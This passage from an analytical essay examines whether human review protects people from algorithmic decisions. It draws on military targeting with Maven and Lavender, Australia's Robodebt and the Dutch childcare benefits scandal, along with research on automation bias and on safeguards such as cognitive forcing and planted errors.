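Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, twenty people would have a combined 72 seconds of working time for each decision, compared with the 108 seconds the benefits reviewers had. If an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and a commander split that time equally, each would have 18 seconds. A commander who personally settled all 1,000 cases would have 3.6 seconds for each.

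This pace is a goal, and no one has shown that units reach it in combat. Some decisions are also quick, such as dismissing a yellow box around a farm tractor.

In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Terrill reports that defence officials give a figure of more than 2,000 targets for the first 96 hours. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on a target, because planners may have studied many of them long before the war.

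### How to spend the time saved

The military has good reasons to want speed. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company's satellites collect in a day. A missile launcher may drive away while officers pass printouts between offices, and an enemy with a faster system may fire first. According to Drone Wars UK's *The Datafication of War* (2026), the ambition to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it dates back to the end of the Cold War, long before today's AI.

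Software may be more consistent than human analysts because it doesn't get tired. Stanley said that analysts who had to stare at screens for 16 hours became distracted and missed things. But software's results can still vary. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that his analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Licklider made the same complaint in 1957, though his ratio was less extreme. The complaint leaves open what the military should do with the hours that software saves.

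Suppose analysts used to need 100 minutes per target, 97 to collect information and 3 to think about it. If software cuts the collecting to 7 minutes, a commander could keep the same number of targets and give each one 93 minutes of thought, or keep the thinking at 3 minutes and get through ten targets in the time one used to take. The tenfold increase in Iran suggests that the Pentagon has used much of the gain to strike more targets, though it may also have used some for better analysis.

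Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that prioritizing speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification" that targets are not civilian. Mosley denied that Palantir's software rushes decisions and attributed the faster pace to greater efficiency. He is right that analysts can work efficiently without hurrying, but a commander who sets a target of 1,000 decisions an hour forces them to hurry. Schwarz's objection therefore applies most strongly to how armed forces use such software, which could also give analysts more time to verify each target if commanders wanted fewer strikes.

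### How often is the software right?

Few figures on Maven's accuracy are public, and those are old. According to press reports from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. The software did worse outside deserts, which featured in much of its training data. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate. It also claims that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing.

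Even a perfect score in such a test would answer only part of the question, because a model that recognises every lorry still can't determine from a picture whether a particular lorry carries ammunition or flour.

Records of actual strikes are also hard to interpret. Banner and Backbone cites a count by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, of strikes in Somalia attributed to American forces. There were 64 in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 39 to 52 per 100 strikes. But over the same period the United States loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so the figures can't show what the software contributed. They do give reason to doubt any general claim that AI has made strikes safer for civilians.

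### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval site and had once been part of it. A wall had separated the two for at least nine years, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The United States has not acknowledged the strike. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

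It has not been established whether AI had any part in selecting the school. The legal scholar Diane Marie Amann and her co-authors write in a Just Security article, summarised in Banner and Backbone, that AI "appears to be at play", and they call for an investigation. They also relay a Bloomberg report that about three dozen people took part in the chain of decisions, and that Pentagon investigators found those involved were highly confident throughout that the building was a military objective. They write that some people may have knowingly relied on data that were years out of date, and that commanders may have gone ahead despite warnings in the targeting database. The Pentagon has not released its review.

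If that account is right, the strike had many humans in the loop. Suppose each of 36 people had a 10 per cent chance of noticing that a building was a school. The chance that everyone would miss it would be about 2 per cent if they all checked independently, but could be close to 90 per cent if they all relied on the same outdated entry. Adding a second source of information therefore helps much more than adding approvals.

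More software might provide that source. Several targeting experts hope automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report. Such a check might have helped in Minab, but not if commanders were prepared to ignore its warning.

### Lavender

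The most detailed public accounts of hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said reviewers often spent only seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

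The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Part of this disagreement could come from the difference between rules and practice, since an army may require an independent examination that its officers skip. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. If the officers are right, the human check was almost useless against the most important kind of mistake, because a civilian man whom the system wrongly listed would pass it every time. Lavender is a separate system from Maven, and the accounts are not evidence of how American officers work.

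### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A revision in January 2023 left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

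The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners can often spend days deciding whether to strike a building. But an officer can't learn from the word "appropriate" whether 18 seconds is enough. Campaigners want a stronger standard of "meaningful human control".

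It is also debatable whether the directive covers Maven, which proposes targets but does not itself fire the weapons. International negotiators have mostly focused on weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Their talks in Geneva collapsed on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A treaty on such weapons might not have applied to Maven anyway.

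In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces choose what to attack. A new chapter on the future, approved in April 2026 without public notice, foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to those "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would move from in the loop to on the loop, as defined earlier. The chapter says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in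 the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement covers only current practice, and the Pentagon decides which decisions are "critical".

The law of war places its duties on people, whatever the software does. Banner and Backbone quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the precautions a person must take "may be more significant" when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. On that reading, a commander who automates more of the work should check more carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

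In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into statute and add some detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. If Congress passes it, investigators of a strike like the one in Minab should at least be able to find out whether software proposed the target and which data it used.

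## Does a human reviewer protect people who claim benefits?

Public inquiries have examined benefits systems much more closely than outsiders can examine military targeting, and two national scandals suggest that a human reviewer is not enough to protect claimants. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software calculated debts and notified people of them with almost no human checks. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, civil servants reviewed the applications that software selected, but the tax authorities still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

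### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

People on Australian benefits had to report their income every fortnight because each fortnight's payment depended on it. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began comparing these reports with income data from the tax office, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The tax data usually covered a much longer period, and the department often divided the income evenly over that period and treated the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

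Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. A student works for the first half of the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then stops work and studies for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income and receives the full $600 each time, so she owes nothing.

Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would fall by $400 (half of the $800 above the threshold) to $200. The software calculates that she was overpaid by $400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,200. With the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add, she would owe $5,720.

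Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't, as the Royal Commission's expert explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. It is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The method can also miss real debts, so even an official concerned only with recovering public money had reason to object to it. If the student had secretly earned $500 a fortnight while on the benefit, and nothing before that, she would owe $1,950, but averaging would find a debt of only $325.

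### The officers and their enquiries

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but as part of a fuller investigation. The Royal Commission listed what changed, and Self-Employed Australia, a business group, has reposted the list. Compliance officers used to contact recipients, examine their files and ask employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to supply details that contradicted this data or face a debt.

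The scheme went through several versions. BTW Media notes that staff did the work manually in 2015 and became more involved again in later years. The most automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention, began in 2016. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that phase.

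According to Information Age, the department could make as many interventions in a week without officers as it had usually made in a year. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports more than 20,000 notices a week. If a proper check takes two hours, checking that many would require more than 1,000 full-time officers, so the department could hardly have kept up that pace with officers checking every notice.

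An officer with the student's payslips could have cleared her in minutes, but one who had only the averaged figure and instructions to trust it would have confirmed the debt. Under the old system, officers protected people by making enquiries, and having an official sign each notice would not have replaced those enquiries.

### What the Royal Commission found

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme's income averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission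 report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly $4,000 each. The government settled a class action in 2020, reduced the debts calculated by income averaging to zero and apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. People who had already paid them were therefore due a refund.

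IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer, who summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is partly true, but human review could not have made an unlawful calculation lawful. In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned the Department of Human Services that the scheme might need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose that officials intended to use income averaging as the scheme did, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Tribunal members later repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued.

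Only two of the 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions, while at least 17 concern government lawyers or legal advice. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became policy, but was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

### A reviewer who did not know why

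The Netherlands covers part of the childcare costs of working and studying parents, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. The tax authorities pay in advance and calculate the correct amount afterwards. In 2013 they introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

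The developers derived several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that officials considered correct with others they considered incorrect. Each factor that applied to an application added one or more points, depending on the factor's weight, and the total was the application's risk score. The tax authorities automatically approved applications with low scores, and a civil servant reviewed those with the highest. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer rewriting it.

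Reviewers had the application but weren't told why the model had given it a high score. One factor that raised the score was not being a Dutch citizen. Reviewers couldn't correct for that if they didn't know it had affected the score.

The review also came too late to prevent the first harm, because the tax authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application. The imaginary benefits agency did the same when it held back money from the 400 people on its list. The tax authorities' reviewers then asked parents for more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer.

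Even a perfect reviewer cannot correct a biased selection. Suppose 2,000 foreign citizens and 8,000 Dutch citizens apply for a benefit for parents. In each group, 10 per cent of the applications contain an error. The model gives its highest scores to 600 foreign citizens and 400 Dutch citizens, but is no better than chance at finding errors within either group. A reviewer who checks these 1,000 applications flawlessly will find 60 errors among the foreign citizens and 40 among the Dutch.

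| | Foreign citizens | Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Applications with an error | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Reviewed | 600 (30%) | 400 (5%) |
| Errors found | 60 (3%) | 40 (0.5%) |

Foreign citizens are six times as likely to face a penalty, even though they make mistakes no more often and the reviewer treats every file the same. If the model then learns from these results and counts every unreviewed application as correct, foreign citizens will appear six times as likely to make mistakes. Amnesty describes the actual system as a discriminatory loop of this kind.

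The gap would disappear if the office could review all 10,000 applications. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that when an agency works strictly down a ranked list, relative differences between groups can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. They study how agencies allocate help, such as housing for homeless people, but the same arithmetic applies when agencies choose whom to scrutinize.

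### What the Dutch authorities found

The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authorities had processed nationality data unlawfully, and fined them €2.75 million in late 2021. It called their handling of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's summary of the decision, the tax authorities had not needed the data to assess applications, fight organised fraud or classify risk. They should have deleted it in January 2014, but in 2018 they still held dual nationality data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens. They have since deleted the data and stopped using it in the model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

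Amnesty went further and called the model racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. That reply is unconvincing, because whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen changed the score. The government might have had a better defence if it had shown that foreign citizens made more mistakes for an innocent reason, such as difficulty with Dutch forms. But that would have been a reason to make the forms clearer or help people fill them in, rather than to stop their payments.

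### What the civil servants added

The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, but civil servants labelled people fraudsters. According to Amnesty, they could do so however small the mistake was. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything a family had received and stop all future payments. Families on low incomes often owed the most, because they had received the most.

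If someone already marked as a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authorities applied a second label by rule, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether it was true. Parents with this label could no longer repay in instalments. The rule required no artificial intelligence, and it could harm a family much more than a high risk score could.

Civil servants also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. In a related case, an internal investigation found that tax staff had instructions to consider people's nationality and appearance when assessing fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Adding a human reviewer to such a process does not necessarily make it fairer.

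People's prejudices can also enter a model through its training data. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applicants based on its staff's past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Amsterdam faced the same risk with a more recent welfare model. The model's 15 inputs did not explicitly include gender or racial background, but its developers trained it on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, warns that those investigations may reflect caseworkers' biases. A human reviewer may then judge the model's output with the same prejudices that helped produce it.

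### Software, law, policy and management

Both scandals had several causes, and software was only one of them.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Calculated debts and sent notices in huge numbers | Chose whom to investigate, partly by citizenship |
| Law | Did not permit debts based on averaging alone | Officials read it so rigidly that a small mistake could cost the whole benefit |
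| Policy | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Money recovered had to cover the cost of detecting fraud |
| Management | Continued despite legal warnings and tribunal defeats | Refused to explain decisions to parents |

If Australia had kept income averaging but had officers simply apply it instead of software, the debts would still have been wrong and unlawful. There would have been far fewer of them, because the software's main effect was to increase their number. Some officers would probably also have noticed the problem or listened to someone who had.

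If Dutch officials had picked applications to check at random rather than with the model, the harsh penalties would still have ruined families over small mistakes. Foreign citizens would have made up a smaller share of those affected, at least until civil servants began searching by nationality. The model therefore helps explain who suffered, but the severity of the harm came mostly from the rules and how officials applied them. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair.

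The policy also limited what reviewers could do, because it did not allow for individual circumstances. A civil servant who believed that a mother had simply forgotten to sign a contract had little room to treat her case differently. Knowing the reason for her score would have helped the civil servant address discrimination, but not reduce the penalty. The recovery target made leniency even harder, because families that kept their benefits contributed nothing towards the cost of the system.

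The problem continued after the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Three years later, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Avola and the caseworker's final say

Dutch public bodies now publish algorithm registers, lists of the software they use and its safeguards. One city's register includes Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare. According to the register, Avola does not decide anything automatically, and caseworkers have the final say.

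Avola is a rule engine. Its developers have translated the written law into a series of conditions, and legal experts have checked the translation. Avola applies those conditions to an applicant's data and recommends an answer. Unlike the childcare model, it doesn't learn from past cases or predict who might be dishonest.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the assurance about the caseworker. They worked with eight people: four from the city, two from municipal ombudsmen's offices (which mediate between residents and the city) and two from civil society organisations. Using a method from industrial safety, the researchers began with a harm to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, mapped who controls and informs whom, and looked for points where a safeguard could fail.

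In one of their scenarios, the applicant's official records are out of date. The program, Avola, applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker refuses the application, trusting the program because it "implements the law". The applicant complains, but staff handle the complaint without comparing it with others. Nobody notices a pattern, so the fault affects the next applicant too.

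This case is hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and the city gave them internal documents that few agencies would share. But they argue that outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard works. They call the register's statement about caseworkers a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because it leaves out the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. One participant wondered whether caseworkers were short of time, or had to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation and have colleagues check their reasons.

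The city's own rights assessment includes a question about how the city measured Avola's errors. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If Avola handled 5,000 applications a year, an error rate of 1 per cent might seem marginal, but it would affect 50 households. The supplier may measure errors more carefully, but the assessment reports no such measurements. Without error figures, the public can't know whether caseworkers correct Avola's mistakes, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County sometimes did, or approve them.

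### The case for automating openly

The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than a ban on software in benefit decisions. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a body to audit such systems.

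There are good reasons to automate simple rules. If a benefit rises when a child is born, a program can increase the payment the same night, while a caseworker might take three weeks. The program will treat two families in the same position alike, whatever their surnames. It can also record each step, which makes it easier to give reasons for a decision. In a submission to the Royal Commission, Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, argued that automation is most suitable for prescriptive rules and must not displace discretion where fairness requires it.

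An openly automated decision may also be easier to contest than a human decision shaped by a hidden score. If a letter had told the student that the department divided $26,000 by 26, she could have spotted the mistake herself. The Dutch parents couldn't challenge their scores because they didn't know the scores existed. Under the European law discussed earlier, a claimant may also have stronger rights when a machine decides alone than when an official has looked at the case. An agency that adds a token reviewer could therefore leave people worse protected.

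Robodebt was not a fair test of this idea, because the government hid its use of income averaging even from Cabinet. But it does reveal a weakness, since the department kept averaging other people's incomes even though many people had successfully challenged their debts. A single ruling against a published rule should help everyone the agency applies that rule to, but only if others hear about the ruling and the agency follows it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing important first-instance rulings on social security.

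The right to contest a decision helps some people more than others. If an agency sends 1,000 wrong notices and 100 people object, it may correct those 100 and keep the other 900 people's money. People who are ill, homeless or unable to read the notice are among the least likely to object. An officer who makes enquiries before sending the notice protects them better than a right to appeal afterwards.

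Automating a decision can harm claimants even when the decision is in their favour. The Dutch tax authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications, paid in advance and calculated the final amount later, so an approval based on a wrong income could leave a family with a large debt at the end of the year.

A simple rule can also depend on facts that are hard to establish. Software can perfectly apply a rule that takes 50 cents off a benefit for each dollar of income above a threshold. Robodebt failed because the department did not know what people had earned in each fortnight and relied on software-generated estimates instead. A date of birth from an official register is usually safe enough to act on automatically, but an estimated income needs supporting evidence before a person or software uses it to calculate a debt.

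## What would make human review effective, and who answers when it fails?

Before Robodebt, Australian officers protected claimants by making enquiries. Dutch reviewers could do much less because they didn't know why the model had picked a family. Many laws require only that a person take part in the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such laws can do harm by making people feel safe about systems that nobody is effectively checking.

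### Green's argument

Green's first premise is that governments treat human review as a central safeguard. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about American risk scores. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green selected documents that discuss human oversight, so his count shows how governments word such policies, not how many governments have them.

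His second premise is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Much of his evidence is the research on automation bias and judges' overrides discussed earlier. He adds a study of police in London, who judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. He also reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Review is difficult partly because an agency buys a model that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the model's mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is persuasive when reviewers have only the data the model had, but less so when they have other information, as child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did from listening to the calls. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study, and he assumes review is ineffective unless an agency provides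 evidence that it works.

Green concludes that requiring human review legitimizes flawed systems. One example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

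The court used human discretion to answer an objection to the software, but the case doesn't show that it would otherwise have banned the score. Green also doesn't compare places that require human review with places that don't. The step from "review often fails" to "requiring review makes things worse" is therefore the least certain part of his argument. Finally, he claims that the requirement moves blame from the people who chose the system to the front-line staff who use it.

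### Justifying the system first

Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and test the proposed human review before it relies on either. He would ban some uses, such as police face recognition. For the rest, he would base the role of people on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed open and rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make the decision worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

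The experiments would usually begin with members of the public, because such tests are quick, and then move to the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the agency's plan. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Before signing the contract, the hypothetical benefits agency could give a dozen caseworkers 500 old claims with known outcomes, with false merges added to some of them. If the caseworkers caught few of the errors with 108 seconds per claim, the agency would have to improve the process or do without the function. The trial would cost little compared with wrongly suspending thousands of payments. However, people may work more carefully when they know they are being watched, and an intelligence agency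 can't publish much of its report on such a trial. A council might also approve a bad system and give it more legitimacy than a tired reviewer would, although the public would at least know who had approved it.

### The case for an imperfect reviewer

A defender of human review can answer that a reviewer who catches one wrong suspension in four still keeps some tenants in their homes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that officials can work well with an algorithm. In a randomised trial (N = 4,681), child-protection workers used an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically.

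The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so the fall in injuries shows that the tool helped the workers. Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but they estimated this, because the trial had no group of cases decided by software alone. Even so, the evidence comes from caseworkers in the field, and it counts against treating Green's second premise as a general law.

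Human review may also give people someone to appeal to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that research on oversight focuses mostly on whether the official judges well, and less on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A back-office reviewer whom a tenant never speaks to doesn't help with that, but an official who answers the telephone and can restore a stopped payment the same day does, even if that official has never prevented an error in advance.

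Green could accept much of this, since he would keep reviewers where tests show they help. He objects to treating their presence as a reason to adopt the system.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One simple remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before the software shows its answer. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that interrupts people so that they think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one version people answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if they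 clicked a button.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately, with an explanation, identified the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who answered the same questions without AI. Forcing raised accuracy from 8 to 27 per cent, closing a little under half of the gap. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

Across all the questions, however, forcing made no significant difference: 57 per cent of answers were correct against 56 per cent. People who rejected more wrong suggestions probably also rejected some right ones. This tradeoff benefits an agency only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the suggestion is to stop someone's rent money.

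A first judgment also doesn't stay independent once the reviewer sees the output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, whether or not it was better. A pathologist who first said 30 per cent and then saw 50 would end up near 40. The AI's estim
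ate appeared to influence them more under time stress.

Confidence can make people less likely to defer to an AI. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 per cent. This protects good judgments only if confident people are usually right.

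Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested something closer to reviewing a proposal with its decision log in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI set out its plan before the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both kinds may have had no benefit or even done harm. Yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an agency shouldn't choose a safeguard by asking reviewers which one they like. For Mary Okafor's proposal, a good question would be "What does this assume about whose wages these are?"

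Forcing also failed in a task much closer to government work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

### Explanations that are easy to check

In five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. This may partly explain why earlier research on explanations conflicts. A reviewer can check "These wages come from a payroll record with a different date of birth" by looking at one record and one date, but to check "The overall pattern is consistent with undeclared income" she has to investigate the whole case.

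*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper about regulated firms, recommends asking vendors less about accuracy and more about whether the system signals its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations. It also suggests running the same input three times and confirming that the cited passages exist, which are both easy tests.

No explanation can list what the software failed to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but nothing in the text shows that a precedent is missing, so only someone who repeats the research will discover the omission. An agency that wants to find omissions therefore needs staff to work through some cases from the beginning without the software's output.

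The form of the output matters too. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an emergency-call experiment in which people were "highly influenced" when a biased system told them what to do, such as call the police. The researchers contrasted these instructions with flags that marked a risk of violence and left the response to the person. Green sees tools that support a decision without recommending one as a promising direction for research.

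A reviewer may also need a way to express doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't let reviewers record doubt. The benefits agency could add a third button that keeps the payment going while someone checks with the claimant.

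### Planted errors and override records

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners frequent feedback and lets airports measure the screeners' performance.

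Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted targets can also improve the search itself. Students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with a T and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one.

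The benefits agency could plant proposals that it knows to be wrong, with the action disabled so that nobody loses money. If reviewers stopped 30 of 100, their catch rate would be 30%. But if every planted error were a false merge, reviewers might not get better at spotting other errors, such as a misread medical certificate. Reading a case file is also very different from looking for a letter, so the agency could trust the measured catch rate more than the hoped-for improvement in reviewers' performance.

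Planners have to assume what share of errors reviewers catch when no one has measured it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the American food benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors that software flags. It then varies that percentage and counts how many jurisdictions would reach their target.

| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | Review of flagged cases only | Combined with ordinary review |
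|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 jurisdictions | 24 jurisdictions |
| 100% | 21 jurisdictions | 27 jurisdictions |

In this simulation, mediocre reviewers reached more targets than perfect ones if ordinary review also covered cases the software had not flagged. That supports checking a random sample of the 19,600 claims below the cutoff, though real reviewers may not behave like simulated ones.

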